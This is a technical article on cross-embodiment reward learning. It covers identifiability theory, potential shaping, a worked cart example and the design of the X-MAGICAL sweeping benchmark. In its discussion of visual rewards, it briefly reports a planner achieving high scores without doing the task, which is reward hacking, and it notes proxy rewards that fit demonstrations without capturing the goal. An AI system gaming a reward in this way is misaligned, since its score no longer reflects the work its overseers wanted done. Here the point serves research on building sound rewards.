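# How to test whether a learned reward transfers between robot bodies, and what simulation can show

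## What it means for a reward to transfer to another body

Cross-embodiment reward learning is a robotics technique for reusing demonstrations of a task when the learner's body differs from the demonstrators'. A program fits a scoring function, called a reward, to recordings of agents doing the task. An agent with a different body then practises the task by trial and error, using the score to improve. The reward has transferred if the score still guides this agent towards finishing the task.

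Roboticists call a robot's body its embodiment. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) defines this as the mix of sensing, shape, joints, dynamics, motors and low-level control through which an agent physically interacts with the world. These vary between robot models, and they change within a single robot as motors wear and engineers recalibrate controllers. Demonstrations are expensive to collect and are usually useful only for the robot that recorded them. A reward that still worked on a different body would let engineers use old recordings for new robots.

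### A sweeping task and its vocabulary

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tested a method for learning rewards from videos on a task where a robot pushes three loose blocks into a marked zone in a flat arena. The four robot bodies were a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick, and a gripper, which is a round body with two arms that open and close. The task is simple enough to illustrate all the terms a reader needs.

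The agent is the stick together with the program that drives it. The state s consists of the stick's position and direction and the positions of the blocks. In each state, the agent picks an action a, which is to move forward, move back or turn. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick its action. The reward r(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. In the sweeping task, the ground-truth reward is the fraction of blocks inside the zone when the attempt ends, which the simulator computes from their exact positions.

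Zakka and colleagues count the agent's body as part of the dynamics. If the long stick and the short stick start in the same spot, facing the same three blocks, and each drives forward, the long stick moves all three blocks and the short one moves perhaps one. The same state and action lead to different next states, so the two sticks have different dynamics even though the arena is the same.

Reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy when the reward is known. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. In the common version with discounting, that sum is

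J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually does not know T. It acts, sees what happens, and shifts its policy towards whatever scored well.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a competent agent at work, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and identified the main difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the recorded one. Identifiability is the problem of how far data can narrow that set.

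Often the recording is only a video, which shows the stick turning and the blocks sliding but not the force and torque commands behind the motion. When a person demonstrates, there are no motor commands to record. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that work from such recordings of states without actions.

### Why learn a reward when the bodies differ

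The obvious alternative is to copy the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to do this, uses the demonstrations as labelled examples to train a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each state. It needs no reward and no trial and error, but Burnwal and colleagues point out that it assumes the demonstrator and learner have identical action spaces and dynamics. In their example, a robot with a low speed limit tries to imitate a fast one and cannot use the recorded actions.

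In the sweeping task, this problem is milder between two sticks than between a stick and the gripper. The sticks all accept the same commands and differ only in the effects of those commands, so a short stick can replay a long stick's recording, but it will leave blocks behind. The gripper also has a command to open or close its fingers, which no stick demonstration contains.

Copying states instead of actions solves the problem of missing commands but not the problem of different strategies. In Zakka and colleagues' demonstrations, the long stick could sweep all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often had to move them one at a time. The gripper's demonstrations took 2.3 times as long as the long stick's on average and covered far more of the arena. A gripper that tried to visit the long stick's states in the same order would be imitating a plan it cannot carry out.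 *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022) gives a household example, in which a human hand grabs a bunch of pens and moves them together while a two-fingered gripper carries them one by one. Matching only how often the learner visits each state, in any order, is too loose. Burnwal and colleagues note that agents walking clockwise and anticlockwise round a circle visit the same places equally often.

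All these bodies share the same goal. "Fraction of blocks in the zone" is the same function whether a stick or a gripper did the pushing, and an agent that can practise against it will find a strategy that suits its own shape. This intuition is behind Ng and Russell's much-quoted line, reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) traces its motivation to the same line and makes clear that Ng and Russell were describing a founding premise of reinforcement learning. Nobody had tested that premise across bodies.

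There is good reason to doubt that the premise covers learned rewards. The true reward for sweeping doesn't depend on the body, but a reward fitted to demonstrations might. Suppose every video shows the long stick pushing three blocks forward in a row. A function that rises whenever the blocks move together would fit those videos very well, but it would give the short stick a poor score for correctly moving one block at a time. Mattson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learned rewards are often entangled with the demonstrator's dynamics, so each learned reward has to be tested for this dependence.

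The other objection is that a reward alone can't control a robot, so the new body still has to learn a policy by trial and error. This is easy in a simulator but slow, and sometimes destructive, on hardware. A policy that worked on the new body without further training would be more useful.

### Policy, representation and reward

Research on learning across bodies reports success at several different things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

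A policy transfers when its rule for choosing actions works unchanged on the new body. *UniLatent* (2026) reports an experiment in which policies trained on simulated demonstrations from one commercial arm, the Franka Panda, were run unchanged on two others, the xArm7 and the Sawyer. All three arms have seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and all were commanded by a target pose for the fingertips. The policies succeeded in 80 to 97% of attempts on the Franka and in 0 to 5% on the other two. Since the task, the camera and the rest of the scene stayed fixed, the change of arm accounts for the drop.

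Policies can transfer much better when they are trained on more bodies. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, trained a single policy on simulated arms from a pool of about 800,000, with a description of each arm's joints among the inputs. It succeeded in 63.0% of episodes where both the arm and the scene were new to it, and in 13 of 20 trials on a real arm of a kind it had not trained on. So policy transfer is possible, though here it took a very wide range of training bodies. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, call earlier results mixed because adding other robots' data often gave little advantage over training on the target robot's data alone.

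A visual representation transfers when images of two different bodies at the same point in a task produce similar features. Features are the numbers that a network called an encoder computes from each image, and a policy or a reward can take them as input. Sharing an encoder does not guarantee this similarity. In the *UniLatent* experiment, when both arms used the same frozen, general-purpose encoder, success on the Sawyer was at most 16%. The *UniLatent* method instead renders pairs of simulated images in which two arms hold their fingertips in the same pose, and trains the source arm's encoder to reproduce the target arm's features for the matching image. With this alignment, average success on the two new arms rose to 76.0%. The policy design, demonstrations and commands were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from the representation.

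A reward transfers when an agent with a new body, trained to raise that reward, ends up doing the task. A good visual representation is not enough to ensure this. One simple way to turn an encoder into a reward is to score each frame by how close its features are to those of a picture of the finished task. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, tried this with encoders that already worked well as visual input to a policy, and found that most made poor rewards. They trained their own encoder on videos of people so that distance in feature space would track the time remaining to the goal. With its reward, a standard planner solved about 30% of their robot tasks, and about 45% with a larger search budget. The rival encoders did worse with the larger budget because the planner found ways to score highly without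 doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. Using an encoder only as input to a policy does not expose this problem, because the policy isn't trained to raise a score computed from the encoder's features.

A transferred reward also lets the new robot reach the same goal in a different way, which copying motions does not. Ai and colleagues call this strategy-level transfer and distinguish it from motion-level transfer, in which the new robot reproduces the same movement or pattern of contact with different joints. In their example, one robot can shake out a garment, while another is too slow and has to unfold it step by step. A reward that scores only the state of the garment leaves that choice to the learner. A policy can sometimes adapt in this way too. Fan and colleagues saw their policy use the unusually long last link of the new real arm to reach far targets. But that policy had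 learned how behaviour changes across a vast number of arms, whereas a reward can in principle be learned from three or four bodies, or even one.

### The test

The test uses four bodies, A, B, C and D, that can all do the same task. The experimenter learns a reward from demonstrations by A, B and C only, then freezes it. D, the held-out body, learns a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning, with the frozen reward as its only guide. The experimenter then scores D's behaviour with the ground-truth reward, which played no part in its training. In the sweeping task, for example, one might learn the reward from the three sticks, train the gripper, and count the blocks in the zone. D's score on the learned reward would not show that the reward had transferred, because an agent can raise a faulty reward without moving any blocks. Zakka and colleagues ran this cross-embodiment test four times,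 holding out each body in turn. They also ran a same-embodiment version, in which the learner's own body supplied the demonstrations, to check that the reward worked before testing whether it transferred.

### Which body, which comparison, which world

Any reported result on reward transfer is much easier to interpret if the reader knows which body was new, what the researchers compared, and where they ran the test.

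Ai and colleagues warn that calling a robot "unseen" gives little information about how hard the transfer was. When the medium stick is held out, it falls between two sticks that supplied demonstrations, whereas the gripper falls outside the range of all three sticks. Sridhar and colleagues measured how much such a difference can matter for policies by training on three simulated arms and transferring to a Panda arm that was new to the policy. When the Panda had a gripper familiar from training, and the policy used the larger of their two training sets, the results often matched those from extra data on the Panda itself. The results fell well short when the Panda had its original hand, which was absent from the training set. What the new body contributed also matters. Sridhar and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task from each target robot, while the simulated *UniLatent* tests used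 none but needed a computer model of the target arm. Testing in a new scene does not by itself test transfer to a new body. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on data from 21 kinds of robot and describe their own new evaluation data as coming from six unfamiliar scenes.

The 63.0% that Fan and colleagues report is far above the 17.8% of one well-known policy but only modestly above the 57.9% of their strongest baseline. For a learned reward, the useful comparisons keep the held-out body fixed and change only the reward: another learned reward, the simulator's own reward, or one learned from that body's demonstrations. Without any of these comparisons, a gripper's success at sweeping up three blocks may only show that the task was easy.

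Besides the sweeping task, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated Sawyer arm. They say they had not yet trained a policy on a physical robot. When a result like this is called "real-world", it is worth checking whether that describes the videos or the robot.

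## When a reward can transfer in principle

Many rewards fit the same set of demonstrations, and two of them can produce the same behaviour on the demonstrator's body but opposite behaviour on another. Theory can narrow down when this happens, which helps in choosing the bodies to include in a test.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many of a reward's numbers a policy leaves undetermined. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward r(s, a) consists of |S| × |A| numbers. A policy gives |A| probabilities in each state, but these add up to one, so even a perfectly known policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, which leaves |S| undetermined, one for each state.

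The count and most of the theorems below assume an entropy-regularised expert, which earns a small bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices varied. This expert takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability, so how often it takes its second-best action shows how much worse that action is. An expert that always takes the best action shows only which action is best, which leaves more ambiguity about the reward.

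For the regularised expert, Cao and colleagues found the exact set of rewards that fit a policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expert's behaviour does not constrain v, which can be any function that gives each state a number. Whichever function is chosen becomes the value function, the total future reward that the expert expects from each state. Because the formula also contains T, the demonstrator's dynamics, a learned reward can depend on the body that supplied the data.

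### Potential shaping

The best-known family of interchangeable rewards comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add its discounted change to the reward:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms along an attempt that starts in s₀, discounting as usual:

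[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last, γⁿΦ(sₙ). That term goes to zero as n grows, as long as Φ is bounded. The total for every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy does not change.

In the sweeping task, Φ could be the number of blocks in the zone. The shaped reward then adds γ when a block enters and subtracts 1 when it leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still give a positive reward, but that no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

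Engineers use shaping deliberately, mostly to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transformation other than shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may produce worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment. The theorem implies a problem for anyone learning a reward from demonstrations, because the data cannot separate the true reward from any of its shaped versions.

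### How a reward absorbs a body's dynamics

Shaping does no harm on a new body if s′ is the state that the new body actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out what goes wrong when the learned reward takes only the state and the action as input. If each action has one certain outcome, written T(s, a), a shaped reward of this kind is

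r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

T(s, a) is the state the demonstrator would have reached by taking action a in state s. On a body that reaches a different state, the terms no longer cancel, and the reward may favour the wrong action. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

For example, suppose two carts run on a track with left, middle and right cells. Both accept commands 1 and 2. On cart A, command 1 moves the cart one cell right and command 2 moves it one cell left. Cart B has its motor wires reversed, so the commands have the opposite effects. A cart that pushes against the end of the track stays where it is. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins in the right cell and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

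For cart A, the right-hand cell is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the middle cell 9 and the left-hand cell 8.1. Suppose the learned reward is the true one shaped by these values. In the middle cell, command 1 then scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and command 2 scores 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The full reward is:

| Cell | Command | Cart A goes to | Learned reward | Cart B goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
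| Left | 1 | Middle | 0 | Left |
| Left | 2 | Left | −0.81 | Middle |
| Middle | 1 | Right | 0 | Left |
| Middle | 2 | Left | −1.71 | Right |
| Right | 1 | Right | 0 | Middle |
| Right | 2 | Middle | −0.90 | Right |

On cart A, command 1 is always best under this reward, and it takes the cart to the goal. On cart B, command 1 is still always best under the reward, so the agent drives to the left-hand end and stays there with the highest score available. A reward that depends only on the cell, with a value of 1 in the right-hand cell, avoids this problem. The agent learns by trial and error that command 2 moves cart B right, and from the middle cell it collects a discounted total of 9 instead of 0.

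The error comes from storing cart A's outcomes under the names of its commands. Shaping alone does not cause it. If the experimenter recomputes the shaped reward from the cell that cart B enters, command 2 in the middle cell scores 0, command 1 scores −1.71, and cart B moves in the correct direction.

Fu and colleagues showed that a natural learning method, given states and actions as input, converges on a reward with this choice of Φ. That reward is the advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the demonstrator's best one. Training on it amounts to imitating the demonstrator's actions.

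### When a state-only reward is enough

To separate the reward from shaping, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner practises making its steps look like the expert's. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s is the current state and s′ is the next. The h terms can absorb any shaping, so after training the experimenter discards them and keeps g as the reward. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, which doesn't affect any decision.

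Fu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a learned reward works under all dynamics if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward reproduces the expert's optimal behaviour, and the demonstrator's dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof starts from the fact that a fitting reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term. If neither reward depends on the action, the shaping term can't either, so Φ must have the same value at every state the agent could reach next from a given state. Chains of links extend this equality to all states, so Φ is constant, and so is the difference between the two rewards.

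A robot that has to move one square at every step on a chessboard does not meet the linking condition. From a black square it can move only to white squares, and from a white square only to black ones, so no chain connects the colours. A learned reward could include a bonus for white squares without changing this robot's behaviour, because it lands on white every second step whatever it does. But a new robot that can stand still might stay on a white square to collect the bonus.

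When actions have random outcomes, linking is not enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes, for a different purpose, a two-state environment that shows why. The next state is random and the agent's action has no influence on it. Chance alone links the two states, and the expert's behaviour fits the true reward and its exact opposite equally well. Actions must therefore also affect the probabilities of the next state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a condition from Cao and colleagues that covers this case. It uses the table Tₐ of next-state probabilities under each action a. Each action's table is subtracted from the first action's table, and the differences are stacked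 into one matrix. One demonstrator identifies a state-only reward, up to a constant, when this matrix has rank |S| − 1, meaning that it has |S| − 1 linearly independent rows. Cart A on its own meets the condition, with rank 2 for three cells.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Read literally, this contradicts the shaping theorem, because r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) works under all dynamics and also depends on the next state, s′. It is safer to read the converse as applying to rewards that take the action as input instead of its actual outcome.

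### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations. The smallest had 16 states, 4 actions and random dynamics, with a reward for acting in one particular state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward. Under new random dynamics, a policy trained on this recovered reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on the state-action version's reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

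In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went round a wall on the left, and in the test maze the way through was on the right. The third test changed the body. The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the learner was the same ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

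| What guided the learner | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Demonstrator's policy, copied by imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward and the copied policy both sent the point along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

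The ant result is more mixed. The state-only reward was the only learned reward that got the damaged ant to move forward. The ant also changed its gait, from running sideways when healthy to facing forwards and crawling on its hind legs when damaged. Rewards are attractive for transfer because they allow this kind of change in strategy. But the damaged ant scored only about 41% of what it achieved with the true reward. With only one altered body, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the reward's form and how much from errors in fitting it.

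Restricting a reward to states can also lower performance when the learner and demonstrator have the same body. On a standard running task with a simulated "half-cheetah", the state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version 1,839.8. The gap was much smaller on the healthy ant, at 1,089.3 against 1,238.6. A state-only reward cannot include a preference about the actions themselves, such as a penalty for effort, so it suits tasks defined by an outcome.

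### Learning from several kinds of dynamics

If the true reward depends on actions, demonstrations from one expert can't identify it, but demonstrations from two might. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward are enough to recover it up to a constant, provided their environments differ sufficiently or they discount the future at different rates. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of the condition. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different one in the second can produce the same reward function.

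Rolland and colleagues turned this into a check that a computer can run. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the next-state tables for action a on the two bodies, γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors, and I the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ ], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1

Each body alone leaves |S| numbers undetermined, so two bodies give 2|S| unknowns. The reward for every state and action must be the same for both bodies, and the rank is the number of unknowns this requirement determines. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the only remaining unknown is the harmless constant.

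For carts A and B together, the rank is 5, which equals the required 2 × 3 − 1. Demonstrations from both carts rule out the misleading reward in the table above, because cart B's expert keeps choosing the command that this reward penalises. If cart B were a copy of cart A in a different colour, the two halves of the matrix would be identical and the rank would fall to 3. Neither that copy nor any further copies would add any information to what cart A provides.

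The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the bodies share the same finite sets of states and actions, that the experts are optimal for the same reward in the entropy-regularised sense, and that the experimenter knows their policies exactly. Under these conditions, quite small differences between the bodies are enough to recover the reward. In a 100-cell grid, Rolland and colleagues recovered it up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2.

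If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the reward can't be identified, however many experts are observed. For example, an agent can't influence the wind, so its behaviour can't reveal a bonus it receives whenever the wind blows north. But such a bonus wouldn't mislead a new agent either, as long as that agent can't influence the wind. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the existing experts will work there if and only if an expert in that environment would add no new information about the reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts facing different wind patterns met this condition for other patterns, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

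### What changes with limited data

Experimenters work from recordings rather than exact policies, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank test can then be badly misleading. They pair the environment in which actions do nothing with one in which an action shifts the odds by a tiny amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is small, the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, and limited data can't rule it out. An agent trained on the reversed reward in a third environment, where it can choose to stay in the good state, learns to leave.

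Their alternative measures how different two bodies are on a continuous scale. The shaping terms that are invisible on one body form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and so do those for the other body. The two subspaces always share the constants. Beyond that, the angle between them, θ₂, indicates how well one body's data can expose the other's ambiguities. Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics at all loses at most

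ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

measured by the true reward, where η and σ are constants of the problem. A small angle makes the bound useless unless the fit is extremely good.

A second theorem covers learning from a single demonstrator. It bounds the loss on a new body in terms of the fitting error and the largest angle between the demonstrator's subspace and the new body's. So a reward learned from one body can transfer to bodies with similar dynamics, even when it is ambiguous in general.

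Both results assume finite sets of states and actions, experts that give every action a nonzero probability, and dynamics under which every state gets visited. The constants are also very large. With five actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the entropy-regularised bound is 5¹², or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the results as worst-case guarantees, and I would not use them to calculate how many demonstrations a real test needs.

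Their own experiment supports the direction of the result. They learned a reward from two experts in a grid world, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and varied the wind's strength. They tested the reward under a south wind, and in still air with the meanings of the movement commands rotated, much like the rewired cart. As the winds got stronger, the two experts' dynamics differed more and the reward transferred better to both test environments.

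With one source body and no restriction on the reward, the remaining option is to resolve the ambiguity by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, which supplies the |S| missing numbers. But the demonstrations can't confirm the convention, and a wrong one can produce the wrong behavior in a body with different dynamics.

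*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the dynamics in which to collect demonstrations when each demonstration is hard to collect. It splits the loss on a new body into two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter for the new body but that none of the demonstrators' dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations from the same demonstrators cannot reduce it.

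They tested this in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using sets of ten dynamics. When all ten were equivalent, it made little difference which ones the expert demonstrated in. When they were uniformly diverse, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations was 18.18 hundredths of a reward unit if the expert used only one dynamics, and 3.15 if the demonstrations cycled through all ten. Choosing the most informative dynamics each time lowered it only slightly, to 2.86. The choice mattered more in sets that mixed similar and unusual dynamics, where the loss was 24.36 with one dynamics, 19.59 with cycling and 12.63 with the most informative choice. These experiments used finite environments and rewards that were linear in known features, a much simpler setting than learning from robot videos.

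### Choosing demonstrators for a test

A benchmark's demonstrators must therefore differ in dynamics as well as in looks. Three sticks of the same length in different colours would test whether the vision system ignores colour, but they would provide no more information about the reward than one stick. Sticks of different lengths would provide more, because their dynamics also differ. A designer can check whether the dynamics differ in the simulator by starting each body in the same state, sending the same commands and comparing where the blocks end up.

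The theory also implies that even an ambiguous reward can transfer to a body with similar dynamics, so a held-out body similar to the demonstrators, such as the medium stick, is a weak test.

The theorems assume a shared set of actions, which the sticks and the gripper don't have. A reward computed from images alone avoids that mismatch because it takes no action as input. But the robot is visible in the images, so the reward can still favour the demonstrator's shape or posture. Demonstrations also carry no information about states that the demonstrators can't reach, so at least one demonstrator should have to pass through the half-finished scenes that a gripper moving one block at a time will meet.

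## Building a suite with several bodies and one task

A benchmark suite fixes the task, the bodies, the demonstrations and the inputs to each program, so different groups can run the same transfer test and compare their results. These choices determine how much a success would prove. X-MAGICAL, the suite that contains the sweeping task, is a good example because it is small and its makers documented most of its parts.

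### Separating the demonstrations from the test

X-MAGICAL extends MAGICAL, an earlier suite that had only one body. Toyer, Shah and colleagues built MAGICAL, described in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), because researchers usually tested imitation in the same environment used for the demonstrations, where a program can do well by memorising movements. Some had altered the environment for the test, as Fu and colleagues did when they disabled two of the ant's legs. But each group made its own alterations, and the goal was often just to run forward.

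Every MAGICAL task takes place in a flat workspace where a robot with a gripper moves among coloured blocks and goal regions. A task has three parts, written (S, vᴰ, V). The scoring function S scores a whole attempt from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstration. The demonstration variant vᴰ is the only arrangement of the world in which people recorded demonstrations. V is a set of test variants, for which the learner gets no demonstrations.

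Each variant specifies how to draw the starting positions and physical constants such as friction and motor strength, and how many steps every attempt lasts. The number of steps is fixed because if an attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded, the learner could pick up information about the goal from the ending alone.

Most test variants randomise only one aspect, so the experimenter can see which change made a program fail. One variant shifts the starting positions slightly, and another randomises them completely. Others change the blocks' colours or shapes, or slightly alter friction and motor force. Toyer and colleagues gave each algorithm ten demonstrations per task and averaged its scores over eight tasks. Behaviour cloning scored 0.64 in the demonstration variant, 0.52 with new shapes, 0.39 with new colours and 0.14 with new layouts. So the cloned policies had largely memorised where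 things were, which an overall average would not have shown.

Two of the conditions that Toyer and colleagues set for choosing tasks also apply to a test with several bodies. A person should be able to work out the goal from a handful of demonstrations, and existing methods should already be able to solve the task in the setting where the demonstrations took place. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a failure came from the change of setting, an ambiguous goal or a task that was too hard.

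None of the MAGICAL variants replaces the robot, and they all use the same states, images and commands. The variant with altered friction and motor force comes closest, because the same command moves the robot a little more or less than before, but the robot's shape stays the same.

### One task and four bodies

Zakka and colleagues kept the flat world and added a choice of body. Their suite runs on PyMunk, a physics engine for rigid shapes in two dimensions, and the agent issues eight commands per simulated second. Each attempt starts with the three blocks in a horizontal row with random gaps and the agent somewhere below them. The target zone is at the top of the arena. With three blocks, the ground-truth reward can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

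Zakka and Zeng say they chose sweeping because it takes long enough for different bodies to follow entirely different paths. If the task were to drive to a marked point, all four bodies would do it in much the same way, and a method that merely copied the demonstrator's path would pass a test meant to evaluate learned rewards.

The three sticks differ only in length, which gives the suite a graded difference between bodies. The gripper adds a difference in kind. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022), which used the suite to test a different method, describes how many blocks each body can move at once. The table combines this with the figures that Zakka and colleagues give:

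| Body | Blocks moved at once | Commands | Time limit (steps) | Demonstration length (steps, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 3 | Drive, turn | 50 | 48.0 ± 28.5 |
| Medium stick | 2 | Drive, turn | 100 | 59.9 ± 27.9 |
| Short stick | 1 | Drive, turn | 100 | 81.7 ± 35.0 |
| Gripper | 1 | Drive, turn, close fingers | 100 | 110.8 ± 39.8 |

The second column shows that each choice of held-out body tests something different. If the gripper is held out, the reward is still learned partly from the short stick, which also moves blocks one at a time. The videos therefore already include scenes with one block in the zone and two outside, and only the gripper's appearance and its way of holding a block are new. If the long stick is held out, its strategy is new because no remaining demonstrator moves three blocks together, although it looks like the other sticks.

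The time limits in the fourth column are a reason for caution when comparing results between bodies. The long stick has half as much time as the others because it works faster, so its results reflect a different time limit as well as a different body. Comparing two rewards on the same body avoids this problem.

### What the policy and the reward take as input

The policy receives an exact description of the scene, and the learned reward receives a picture of it. The description is a list of 16 numbers:

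- the agent's position (2 numbers) and the cosine and sine of its heading (2 numbers)
- for each of the three blocks, its position (2 numbers), its distance from the agent and its distance from the zone

The simulator joins the lists from three consecutive steps into one list of 48 numbers, which gives the policy information about how fast things are moving. The picture shows the whole arena in colour from directly above.

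This arrangement makes failures easier to diagnose. Learning to control a robot from images is difficult, so a policy with only a camera might fail because it couldn't locate the blocks, even if the reward were perfect. In X-MAGICAL the policy doesn't have to locate anything. If it learns to sweep under one reward but not another, with everything else unchanged, the reward is the likely cause.

But the arrangement also removes much of the robotics problem. The 16 numbers include each block's distance from the zone, which is very close to what the ground-truth reward measures. A physical robot would need another system to supply these distances during and after training. Success in X-MAGICAL therefore shows that a reward computed from images can guide a learner that is already given the positions of the objects. A designer could test whether the same reward also guides a learner that has only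 a camera by giving the policy images instead of the 16 numbers.

The two inputs also differ in that the picture shows whether the gripper's fingers are open or closed, while the list does not. If a learned reward happened to rise when the fingers closed, the policy would get different scores in situations that its own input described identically, and the difference would act as noise in training. Zakka and colleagues do not report such a problem, but a designer could rule it out by adding the finger position to the list.

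The camera view also involves a trade-off. Toyer and colleagues found that imitation policies coped better with new layouts when the view moved and turned with the robot. Behaviour cloning scored 0.14 on new layouts with that view and 0.04 with a fixed one. X-MAGICAL uses a fixed view, which seems sensible for a reward because the blocks and the zone never leave the frame. The policy doesn't use the image, so the fixed view doesn't hurt it.

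### Where the demonstrations come from

People recorded the demonstrations for MAGICAL. For X-MAGICAL, Zakka and colleagues trained one policy per body on the ground-truth reward, using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran each trained policy repeatedly and discarded the failures until they had 1,000 successful attempts per body. The learner receives videos of these attempts without the commands. In each cross-embodiment test, it therefore learns the reward from 3,000 videos.

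The suite checks a method against a known answer, so using the true reward to produce the demonstrations doesn't make the test circular, as long as that reward isn't used again until the final scoring. Producing demonstrations this way also proves that every body can do the task, which a designer needs to know before blaming a learned reward for a held-out body's failure. All four demonstrators pursue exactly the same goal, as the identification theorems require. Soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for varied choices, which makes the demonstrators resemble the experts in those theorems.

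Human demonstrators would be less uniform, so this data is probably easier to learn from than recordings of people. But discarding the failures makes it harder to learn a reward that scores unsuccessful attempts accurately, because every video ends with three blocks in the zone. An untrained agent spends much of its early practice in scenes that successful videos rarely contain, such as a block jammed in a corner, and the reward has to score those scenes with few or no examples of them. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that their reward must generalise to such states.

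The layout has a weakness that adding more bodies would not fix. The agent always starts below the blocks and the zone is always at the top, so in every successful video the blocks end up higher than they began. A reward that measured only the blocks' average height would fit this pattern. It would probably also train all four bodies to sweep correctly, because pushing blocks upwards is the task in this arena. It would pass every test of a new body but fail if the zone were moved to the left-hand wall.

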